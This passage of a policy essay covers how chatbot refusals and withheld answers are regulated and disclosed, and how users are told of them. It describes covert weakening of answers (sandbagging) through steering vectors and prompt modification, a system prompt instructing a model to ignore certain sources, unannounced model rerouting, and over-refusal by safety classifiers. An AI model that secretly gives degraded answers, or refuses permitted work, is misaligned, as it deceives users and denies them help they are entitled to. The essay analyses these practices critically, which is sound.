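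The existing rules more plausibly cover shared chats. A user who creates a public link asks the provider to store the conversation and show it to others, so it seems reasonable to treat the whole exchange as the user's information, including the model's replies. If the provider disables the link because the content breaks its terms, Article 17 should apply. Articles 20 and 21 also require that the information be available to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties". Lorente and Gardhouse think links don't meet this requirement because ChatGPT has no public directory of shared chats, but this is debatable because anyone with the link can read the conversation.

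They find a clearer case in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users build with their own instructions and files. Any registered user can search for the public ones. OpenAI listed its GPT Store, the directory of these tools, in its 2024 report under the DSA. If the company removes a custom GPT for breaking its rules, the creator has a good claim to all three safeguards, unless the DSA exempts the store as only "a minor and purely ancillary feature" of ChatGPT.

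Article 17 explicitly lists account suspension. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* allow the company to restrict content, limit access to features, and suspend or terminate accounts, and they direct users to its complaint procedures. If ChatGPT hosts prompts, OpenAI must give a statement of reasons to any user it suspends over the content of their prompts, but it probably need not give one to a user who receives fifty refusals and keeps the account.

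Even where Article 17 applies, a provider may struggle to comply with it. Joan Barata, a specialist in freedom of expression law, observed in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that companies do not write all of a chatbot's content policies as rules, but implement some of them at the technical level. Unlike a platform moderator, who can cite the clause that a post broke, a provider may have no clause to cite when a refusal comes from the model's training.

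### How the EU classifies ChatGPT

The EU settled part of the classification question on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the service's declared average monthly users in the EU had reached the threshold of 45 million for the strictest tier of duties. Those duties do not yet apply in December 2026, because the service has until January 2027 to comply.

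The designation rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of people in the EU who use its search function at 159.1 million, which is only part of its user base. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because the chat interface does not always search the web. Its decision does not appear to separate the functions, and it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right. Stan, relaying a report by Politico, says that a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

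The label "search engine" changes little for someone whose question ChatGPT refuses. Article 17 applies to hosting services and Articles 20 and 21 to online platforms, and a search engine is not automatically either. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are a kind of hosting service, but acknowledge that scholars have reached no consensus. Even if they are right, the user still has to show that OpenAI restricted information the user provided. ChatGPT also determines for itself when to search, and does so for 46% of queries by one count they cite. If a classifier blocks a question before any search begins, the refusal does not involve search, which is the part of the service that the EU has most clearly regulated.

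The designation does require OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as one of the "related systems" that the assessment must cover. Freedom to receive information is a fundamental right in EU law, so a serious assessment should consider the legitimate questions a chatbot refuses to answer as well as the dangerous answers it gives. A company that ignores its duties risks a fine of up to 6% of its global revenue. Such an assessment could help users as a group, but it doesn't entitle any individual to a reason or an appeal.

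### Automated decisions in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an organisation processes personal data, regardless of what kind of platform it runs. A prompt linked to someone's account will usually count as personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that produces legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them.

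A classifier that blocks a question without human involvement is automated, but most refusals do not meet the second condition. The regulation's examples of decisions that do are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment with no human intervention. In their guidance on the article, European data protection authorities look for a significant effect on a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, a lasting impact, or exclusion and discrimination. A person who can reword the question or ask another chatbot will find it difficult to show any of these.

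Losing an account is more serious, and a Dutch court has applied Article 22 to a hidden restriction on a user's social media account. The article allows automated decisions that a contract requires or to which the person has explicitly consented, but the organisation must still offer human intervention and a chance to contest the result.

Article 15 of the GDPR may be more useful to an ordinary user. It lets people request the personal data that an organisation holds about them, whether or not an automated decision has affected them significantly. If a provider records that a classifier flagged a particular account, that record is probably personal data, and the user could learn of the flag by requesting it. The provider normally has a month to reply, however, and can withhold material that would harm other people's rights.

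Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closer to a statement of reasons. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The conditions are narrow, however:

- an organisation that uses the system must have taken the decision on the basis of its output;
- the system must be one of those that the Act lists as high-risk, which include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits;
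- the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

General conversation is not on the list. The right also depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed two relevant laws in May 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) describes both. The first, Senate Bill 26-189, replaces the state's 2024 AI law and contains versions of all three safeguards. An organisation must tell people before it uses automated technology to make an important decision about them. If the result is adverse, the organisation has 30 days to provide a "plain language description" of the decision and the technology's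 role in it. The person can then correct inaccurate data and request "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and must not simply defer to the system. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on the disclosures and the review.

These rights depend on the statute's definitions, which the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) sets out in its comments to the attorney general. The technology must process personal data and "materially influence" a "consequential decision", which is a decision about a consumer's access to, eligibility for, or terms of education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. FPF calls the "materially influence" standard untested and finds parts of the definition broader than Colorado's existing privacy law.

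A parent who is refused a child's paracetamol dose probably couldn't use this law. Health care is a covered domain, and the refusal may well delay treatment, but a general chatbot that never gives doses has made no determination about this parent or this child. A clinic's chatbot that reads a patient's details and declines to book an appointment has made a determination about that patient.

The second law, House Bill 26-1263, deals specifically with chatbots, but mainly with their effects on users rather than what they withhold. Operators must disclose that users are talking to AI, estimate users' ages, protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and adopt protocols for conversations about suicide and self-harm. FPF notes an exemption for services limited to a "narrow and discrete topic", which a chemistry revision app might qualify for.

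The law does not require operators to explain refusals, but they must report annually on their self-harm protocols, including the number of referrals to crisis services. The attorney general can also demand other measures of how reliable the safeguards are, and a count of false positives seems to qualify. Without that count, the law could lead operators to refuse more, because they must report on how they handle dangerous conversations but not on how many harmless ones they cut off.

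### A refused poem and a denied benefit

When a housing office's chatbot tells an applicant that she does not qualify for help with her rent, she loses something that these laws protect. A user loses nothing of that kind when a chatbot declines to write a limerick about a bishop, even if both chatbots run on the same model and word their refusals almost identically.

In the EU, she could invoke Article 22 of the GDPR if no official meaningfully considered her case. An official's signature would not necessarily defeat the claim. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. Article 86 of the AI Act would add a right to an explanation, once it and the high-risk rules apply. In Colorado, the office would have to give her notice, a description of the decision and, where commercially reasonable, human review.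 The person who wanted a limerick has none of these rights, and reviewing that refusal would waste a reviewer's time.

A safety classifier's refusal can in effect deny someone a benefit. Suppose the applicant explains that she lost her job after an overdose, a classifier flags the word, and the chatbot ends the conversation before she can finish the form. She cannot proceed, even though nobody has assessed her claim. Colorado's definition includes actions that relate to a person's access to benefits, so she could reasonably argue that the law applies. If it does, the office that deployed the chatbot would have to give her the explanation, even though another company built the classifier. The office could explain the refusal accurately only if the provider's software reported that a classifier, and not the office's own rules, had stopped the reply.

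### Whether American law would permit a duty to explain

If existing statutes don't cover most refusals, a legislature could write one that does. In the United States, the First Amendment limits what such a statute could require, because a law that makes a company explain its refusals compels it to speak.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. A state may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts have disagreed about how the test applies to content moderation.

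Florida passed a law in 2021 that required large social media platforms to give users a "thorough rationale" for each removal, with damages of up to $100,000 per claim. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that this duty was probably unconstitutional. Platforms make millions of such decisions, and the court thought the burden and the potential liability would discourage them from moderating at all. It was more receptive to requiring platforms to publish their general standards. The same year, another appeals court upheld a less demanding Texas law that requires large platforms to notify users of removals, explain the reason and decide appeals within 14 working days.

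In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both judgments because neither court had properly considered the full range of each law's applications. It did not decide whether the explanation duties were valid, but told the lower courts to ask whether the required disclosures unduly burden expression. Two months later, a third appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this requirement forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects, and it applied a much stricter test than the one in *Zauderer*.

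A chatbot provider would use all of these arguments, saying that a refusal is its own expression, so the lenient test should not apply, and that explaining every refusal would be impossibly burdensome. The burden argument is strongest for refusals that come from training, where the provider may not know the reason and could only invent one. It is weak when a classifier has assigned the request to a category, since software can display the category automatically with almost no extra work.

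A statute would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge if it required a short factual message, such as "a safety filter blocked this answer under the biology rule", rather than a reasoned decision in each case. Modest penalties would help, as would an exception for details that could help someone evade the filter. A law that made providers describe their refusals as censorship would probably be struck down, and one that made them define disinformation might be too. Requiring human appeals as well would be riskier, at least until the courts resolve the dispute over the Florida and Texas laws.

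### The duties compared

An ordinary refusal here means that a general-purpose chatbot declines a single request and the user keeps the account.

| Law | Trigger | Duty | Does it cover an ordinary refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | A hosting service restricts a user because the user's information is illegal or breaks its terms | Statement of reasons | Probably not; it can cover a disabled shared chat or a suspended account |
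| DSA, Article 20 | An online platform makes such a decision | Free internal complaint, with staff supervising the outcome | No; it may cover removal of a public custom GPT |
| DSA, Article 21 | A user disputes a decision that Article 20 covers | Good-faith engagement with a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding | No, with the same possible exception |
| DSA, duties of very large search engines | Designation by the Commission | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks; for ChatGPT, by January 2027 | Only as part of a wider pattern |
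| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | No such decision unless an exception applies; usually human intervention and a chance to contest | Rarely |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision with such effects | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Automated technology materially influences a consequential decision | Advance notice, explanation of an adverse outcome, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable | No, unless it affects access to a covered service |
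| Colorado House Bill 26-1263 | A company offers a conversational AI service to the public | Disclosure that it is AI, protection of minors, self-harm protocols and annual reports | No duty to explain it |
| Texas social media law | A large platform removes a user's content | Notice, reason and appeal | No |

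## Telling the user that something was withheld

Few laws require chatbot providers to give notice of an ordinary refusal, so users mostly depend on what providers choose to tell them. An open refusal is at least visible. The harder cases are when the user gets an answer but can't tell whether something is missing from it.

### Seven ways to withhold an answer

A horticulture student might ask a chatbot why organophosphate insecticides and nerve agents poison people in the same way, and why nerve agents are so much deadlier. The answer to the first question is textbook biology, since both poisons block an enzyme that the body needs to switch off signals from nerves to muscles. The answer to the second is closer to weapons design, and a provider may want to withhold some of it, which it can do in at least seven ways.

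| Form | What the user sees | The least a notice should tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | A message declining to answer | That the refusal is deliberate and not a fault |
| Partial answer | Part of what they asked for, perhaps with nothing to mark the gap | Which part is missing |
| Evasive answer | A fluent reply to a neighbouring question, such as how to store insecticides safely | That the original question is still unanswered |
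| Open fallback | An answer with another model's name on it | Which model answered, and which message caused the switch |
| Unannounced fallback | An answer that seems to come from the model they chose | The same, at the moment of the switch |
| Omitted source | An answer with citations and no trace of the excluded material | That a rule excluded some sources |
| Ability removed in training | An ignorant, vague or wrong answer | That the developer deliberately limited the model in this subject |

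*Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) sorts refusals into two groups by cause, condensing a sixteen-category scheme from von Recum and colleagues (2024). In the first group, the model should not answer because of the developer's instructions, the law, the danger of the information, someone's privacy, or content unsuitable for a workplace. In the second, it cannot answer because it lacks a tool or skill, the question makes no sense, or information is missing.

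A notice should at least make clear whether the chatbot is unable to answer or not allowed to. "I can't answer that" could mean either. A student who thinks the chatbot is unable to answer may conclude that nobody knows the answer.

Developers can remove an ability in training instead of teaching the model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the data they used to train several models. The models did much worse on that subject but about as well on unrelated tests. If such a model replies that it doesn't know, the reply is honest. El Touny's scheme would class it as a limit of the training data, along with obscure facts that the data happened not to include. The user can't tell whether the gap is deliberate, and neither can the model unless the developer has given it that information. No event in the conversation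 triggers a notice, so the developer has to disclose the limit in the model's public documentation, and preferably also in its standing instructions, so that the model can mention it when the subject comes up.

Omitted sources are nearly as hard to spot. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company withdrew the instruction. The answers looked normal, and users could find the instruction only because Grok would reveal its system prompt.

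Search engines have a workable notice for this problem. At the foot of many European results pages for people's names, Google warns that it may have removed some results under data protection law. It shows this notice on most such searches, even when it has removed nothing, so that the notice doesn't reveal who asked for removals. A chatbot could do something similar, but only for sources that a rule excluded, since any answer leaves out most of what the web contains.

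### What providers tell their models to disclose

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, addresses withholding more directly than OpenAI's equivalent document. According to the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. Claude may keep its reasons to itself if it judges that prudent, but "it should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping". Anthropic compares this to being a conscientious objector who objects openly.

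The constitution also says that whatever instructions a business gives, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so that they can seek help elsewhere.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new edition as organised around underlying values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

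An earlier edition, from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), has a more specific rule. If the model cannot fulfil an instruction, it should say so explicitly and then attempt the remaining instructions, or simply refuse if there is no way to proceed. This rule fits the student's two-part question well. It belongs to the chain of command, the part of the Spec that settles which instructions prevail. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 revision. An edition from February 2025 also treated some omissions as lies. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* quotes that edition's ban on "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth".

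The 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec adds guidance on memory and other context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation, and that the model should answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately. For example, if ChatGPT gives someone vaguer answers about medication because it remembers that they once described suicidal thoughts, it should explain this truthfully when they ask why.

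Mowshowitz summarises the same pages as telling the model to use context "silently or naturally" where possible. That is sensible for remembering that a user prefers metric units. But when a memory causes the model to withhold something, an explanation on request is too weak, because users who don't notice that something is missing won't ask.

Both documents set out the companies' aims. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons: training lags behind the text, training can't cover every situation, and models may apply what they learned to new situations in unintended ways.

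A more basic limit is that the Spec covers only the model, while the product also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. Anthropic's constitution has the same limit. A model can follow its honesty rules and still be unable to report that a safety classifier stopped its answer halfway, or that the provider's software sent the question to a different model. Of the seven forms, these documents deal best with refusals, partial answers and evasions, which the model itself produces. For fallback, and often for omitted sources, the provider has to build the notice into its software.

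### That help is limited, and why

The Santa Clara Principles call for one notice that states both the restriction and the reason for it. Anthropic's constitution separates the two, which seems right for chatbots. A user who knows that help is limited can look elsewhere at once. The reason is harder to give, because the model may not have access to it and the details could help someone evade a filter.

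Even a notice that gives no reason can help someone testing a filter, who can change a few words at a time until the notice disappears. Anthropic used a version of this argument to justify hidden limits in Fable 5, then abandoned it within days of the launch. The argument has some merit when people are deliberately probing a system, but a provider that acts on it also deceives every legitimate user it flags.

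OpenAI gives reasons mostly by publishing them. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, it commits to giving people "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior", primarily through the Spec. It promises further transparency when it significantly adapts the models' behaviour, for instance to comply with local law, especially where fundamental rights may be at stake. Mowshowitz found these commitments unchanged in the October revision.

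David Kaye made a similar allowance for platforms when he wrote that one with a well-explained general approach could rely somewhat less on individual notices. A public rulebook can explain why a chatbot treats nerve agents differently from insecticides. But the student can't learn from it that today's answer is missing its second half, and few users will read such a long document to find out what might be missing. OpenAI's approach therefore partly explains why help is limited, but users still need to be told in the conversation when it is.

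### Safe completions and the need for a label

The Spec refers to categories of request that require "refusal or safe completion". OpenAI introduced safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes the method. Earlier training taught models to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. That works badly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses, because the model fully answers someone who hides a bad purpose and refuses a student who uses an alarming word.

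The newer training scores the model's answer for helpfulness and for compliance with the safety policy, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward. A dangerous answer gets almost no reward however helpful it is, and an evasive one gets little because it is barely helpful. The model learns to help as much as it safely can, often by staying general where the user wanted specifics. If it does refuse, it can still get some reward by suggesting a safe alternative. Yuan and colleagues reported that the method made models more helpful and the remaining unsafe answers less severe.

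For the horticulture student, this is clearly better than a flat refusal. El Touny also recommends milder or partial answers instead of outright refusals. But a partial answer can hide that anything is missing. Multiplying the scores doesn't by itself reward the model for marking the gap, and an answer that omits the dangerous part without saying so might score well on both. OpenAI says it trains GPT-5 to explain its refusals openly, but the model may not treat an answer in generalities as a refusal.

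A limited answer needs a label when the user asked for something specific, the model deliberately left it out, and a reasonable reader would take the answer as complete. This is close to the test in the February 2025 Spec, which was whether the missing information would materially change the user's understanding. If someone asks roughly how locks work and gets a general description, no label is needed, because nothing they asked for is missing.

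Notice matters most when someone will act on the answer. If a cleaner asks which products are unsafe to mix and the model leaves the most dangerous pair off its list, the cleaner will assume that pair is safe. A label saying that something was withheld would help, but here it is better to name the pair in the warning and leave out any instructions for producing toxic gas. Incomplete safety information can do more harm than a refusal, which would at least prompt the cleaner to read the bottle.

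### How open fallback works on Claude

When Fable's classifiers flag a question, Anthropic's apps announce the switch to an Opus model and label the answer. The label matters as much as the announcement because someone who returns to the conversation later, or a colleague they show it to, can still see that Fable, the stronger model, did not write the answer.

Anthropic committed to notifying users for every flagged request. In June 2026 it extended the arrangement from cybersecurity and biology to requests about developing advanced AI models. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson: "You will see this every time it happens."

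After reading the notice, the user still has to work out how much they have lost. They lose almost nothing if they asked "What is protein?", since any recent model can explain it. On a difficult question about protein folding, the weaker model might make a mistake that Fable would have avoided, so the notice is a reason to check the answer. Anthropic could not easily describe the difference in each case, because it would have to generate the stronger answer to compare the two.

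The model's name is also a clue to the reason, since biology and hacking questions go to different versions of Opus. Most users won't know that, so it would be kinder to name the category in a few words.

Users who turn off automatic switching see the notice before any weaker answer appears. That suits a researcher checking a laboratory protocol, who might copy an answer without looking at its label. Someone who leaves Claude working on a long programming task overnight would probably prefer automatic switching, because a pause could halt the work until morning.

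Businesses that use the programming interface get a stop reason instead of a notice. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's message to developers, which promised that flagged requests would "return a reason for their refusal".

### Two switches at OpenAI

OpenAI has changed users' models without clear notice at least twice. On 2 September 2025 it announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of the model the user had selected. Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many of them liked for its warmth, noticed that some replies read differently. They saw no notice of a change in the conversation. After several days of complaints, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained on X that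 OpenAI was testing a safety routing system that handled each message separately and could temporarily send sensitive or emotional ones to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. He said users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

The reports were therefore accurate, although OpenAI had not kept the plan secret. The case doesn't quite fit the usual meaning of fallback, because GPT-5 was not a less capable model by most measures, and OpenAI said it handled such conversations with more care. But users lost the model they had selected and, in many cases, were paying for, and that alone makes notice important. Someone who confides in a chatbot and finds its manner suddenly changed may also blame themselves for saying something wrong. OpenAI kept the routing and continued to disclose the model only on request.

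The Codex case was fallback in the full sense. Codex is OpenAI's programming assistant. In February 2026, OpenAI released a new model for it, GPT-5.3-Codex, the first that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its own safety framework. Automated monitors checked for suspicious activity and sent traffic flagged as risky to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills. Programmers complained that their assistant had become slower or less able. Their screens still showed the model they had selected, but some confirmed the switch by finding the older model's name in technical logs.

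OpenAI acknowledged in its developer documentation that the monitors could mistake legitimate work for an attack. The company put a message about rerouting in a test version of Codex's command-line tool and promised to add it to the other versions within days. Affected users could regain access by verifying their identity through a programme for trusted security work. OpenAI also said it planned to apply most checks to individual requests instead of whole accounts.

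A label on the answer is enough when a provider reroutes one message, but when it restricts an account, the user needs to know that the restriction will continue, roughly how long it will last, and how to end it. A programmer who doesn't know this may spend days rewriting prompts that aren't causing the problem.

In both episodes OpenAI had told the public about its system, but it hadn't told the affected user at the moment of the switch. A user who has read a blog post about a policy still can't tell from it when the policy has been applied to them.

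### Three notices for half an answer

Suppose the chatbot explains to the horticulture student how both groups of chemicals act on the body, then withholds the part about what makes nerve agents deadlier. A poor notice might read:

> "Toxicity depends on many factors. Always handle chemicals responsibly."

Both sentences are true, but they look like the end of the answer. The student could reasonably conclude that there is no more specific explanation and put that in an essay. An adequate notice marks the gap:

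> "I've explained how both groups of chemicals act on the body, but I've chosen not to answer the part of your question about what makes nerve agents deadlier."

This identifies the missing part and makes clear that the omission was deliberate. It gives no reason, and under Anthropic's constitution it doesn't have to. A full notice goes further:

> "This answer covers how both groups of chemicals act on the body. An automated safety filter withheld the part about what makes nerve agents deadlier, under our chemical weapons rule. The filter sometimes blocks legitimate questions. You can report a mistake with the button below, or ask your course tutor about this topic."

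The full notice also includes the rule that was applied, the use of automation and where the user can go next, much as the Santa Clara Principles recommend for platforms. It doesn't include the words that triggered the filter, so it gives little help to someone trying to evade it.

The full version is better than the adequate notice only if it is true. If the model withheld the detail because of its training, no filter was involved, and the full version's second sentence would be false. A provider can use the full version safely when its software passes the classifier's category to the program that displays the notice. The adequate version is better when the model has to guess what happened, and also for voice assistants, because few people want to hear a paragraph about filters.

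### How a notice fails

El Touny received a vague refusal after asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a think tank's report and a magazine article about the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot cited "blocked content" without saying who had blocked it or why, and gave more detail only when El Touny pressed it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the material.

El Touny thought the refusal could fall into three of the "should not" categories at once: a rule set by the developer, dangerous information, and graphic material. Alternatively, the publishers' websites may have blocked Copilot from reading the pages. In that case Copilot could not have answered, and pasting in the text might have solved the problem. One user's test can't show how often Copilot behaves this way, but the two words left the user unable to choose a next step. El Touny recommends a short, visible disclaimer that explains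 why no response is available and, where possible, offers an alternative.

Too many notices can be as useless as vague ones. If a provider labelled every simplification, most answers about medicine or computer security would carry a warning, and users would learn to skip it as they skip cookie banners. Content warnings make this worse. They describe what the user is about to receive, such as an article about violence, and if a notice that something was withheld appears in the same grey box, people will miss it. It is better to put a one-sentence notice exactly where the gap is, and only for omissions that matter.

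Notice can also disappear when a business builds its product on someone else's model. OpenAI encourages developers to follow its transparency principles but doesn't require them to, because it says the principles may not make sense in every case. It also says that users can always get a transparent experience from its own products, and it trusts that developers who restrict their users too heavily will be less competitive. But customers can't punish a restriction they don't know about or blame on the wrong company. Someone using a revision app may not know which company's model is behind it, so they would have little reason to try ChatGPT instead.

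OpenAI's October 2025 Spec acknowledges that even developers may be unaware of system messages that OpenAI inserts. Anthropic's rule that Claude should always tell users what it can't help with partly solves the problem, since it applies regardless of what the business wants. The rule doesn't help when a classifier stops the reply, because the model can't add an explanation and the stop reason goes to the app's software. Providers could send a sentence written for the user with each block and require apps, as a condition of using the model, to display it or an equivalent in their own style, since a children's app needs simpler wording than a tool for chemists.

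Some applications have no conversation in which to show a notice. A garden supplier might use a model to read two thousand pesticide labels and fill in a spreadsheet, with one column for effects on human health. If the model withholds some entries and the software discards the sentence explaining why, the supplier sees only blank cells and could mistake the most dangerous pesticides for ones with no known hazard. The notice therefore has to be a separate field that the software can check, with one value for "withheld" and another for "none found".

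## Avoiding hidden weakening of answers

For a short time in June 2026, Anthropic's policy for Claude Fable 5 was to give certain users weaker answers without telling them. Apps often fail to show a notice because nobody designed one, but Anthropic left it out on purpose. The company had written down the policy and its reasons, so this is a good case for judging silent degradation.

### What Anthropic disclosed on 9 June

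Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In its launch post, Anthropic listed its classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a rival), and promised to tell users whenever one of them triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the post omitted another category. Anthropic disclosed it only in the system card, a 319-page document of safety tests released with the model.

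This safeguard applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of machine learning chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable itself would still answer, but less well. Quiroz-Gutierrez incorrectly described the policy as passing requests to a weaker model.

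The card named three methods in general terms. Prompt modification alters the request before it reaches the model. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to shift its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a small set of parameters, so flagged requests in effect go to a slightly different model.

Methods for covertly weakening a model's answers can be hard to control. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says, in a passage on the model's welfare, that early prototypes caused "repeated reasoning failures" and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic reported that the launched version did not increase the signs of distress, but this does not show how well the weakening stayed within its intended subject.

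Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations would be affected much more than the 0.03% suggests. If they each sent an average number of requests, about three in ten of their requests would have received a weakened answer. AI developers probably send more requests than the average customer, which would lower that share, but it would still be well above 0.03%.

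The company's stated reason was that Fable might speed up other developers who were building equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would avoid helping the developers most willing to ignore the ban.

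### The reversal and what came after

The policy drew criticism within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected objections from people who don't usually agree. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the claim that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about researchers who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

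Howard and Neyshabur object to the restriction itself, so a notice would not address their objections. Willison welcomed the later change but still wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic kept the safeguard but agreed to make it visible. It announced the change on 10 June, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and revised the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests would now get the same visible fallback as requests about biology and hacking. Anthropic replaced the card's original text two days after publishing it, so articles that quote that text can wrongly suggest that the hidden policy is current.

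The explanation also changed. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards stop adversaries from using Claude to catch up, for example by optimising their own chips. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz gave the reversal an A+ for speed but gave the explanation a B- because he wanted the company to say more about how the mistake happened.

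Anthropic's later changes mostly concern how often the visible safeguards intervene. After a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) prompted the US government to impose export controls, the company suspended access to Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model was back by 1 July with a classifier that blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. The August update sharply reduced biology blocks but kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

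Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) listed adjusted safety interventions among the model's selling points. Anthropic reported in the model's *System Card* (2026) that it had fewer false positives in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, but acknowledged that the classifiers would still block some harmless work and trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

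When Fable 5.2 launched on 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opened by describing its cybersecurity and biology safeguards and did not mention AI development there. This omission does not show that the restriction had ended, since the June launch post had not mentioned it either.

### The case for hiding a filter

In the statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic argued that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", whereas invisible ones "can be targeted more narrowly". Suppose an engineer at a laboratory that Anthropic has banned wants help with a training pipeline. If notices help the engineer find a wording that gets through, the provider has to block everything near the forbidden subject as well, including a student's class project. The provider can block a narrower range of requests, and still help the student, if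 the engineer can't tell which attempts the filter caught.

This is a real advantage, and Anthropic's behaviour after the reversal is consistent with it. When the company made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

But the argument doesn't easily explain why Anthropic hid this filter and not the others. People who want to build weapons or break into networks also have strong reasons to probe a filter, yet Anthropic had told those users about each block from the start. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why AI research requests didn't get a classifier like the rest. Part of Anthropic's explanation was that a robust visible filter takes longer to build and the company wanted to launch quickly, which is a weak reason to deceive customers.

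Secrecy is also least effective against the people it is meant for. A student with one subscription and a deadline probably won't notice a weakened answer, but a well-funded laboratory might well notice, because it can run the code Fable writes, measure how fast its chips perform, and compare the results with another model's.

Anthropic could also have kept the filter narrow in other ways. Mowshowitz mentions removing people from Fable, banning accounts, or approving trusted users in advance. He thinks account bans are almost useless against foreign laboratories, which can open new accounts. But a provider can slow probing, for instance by limiting how many flagged requests an account may send in a day, and still tell users each time a request is flagged.

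### What hidden weakening does to users

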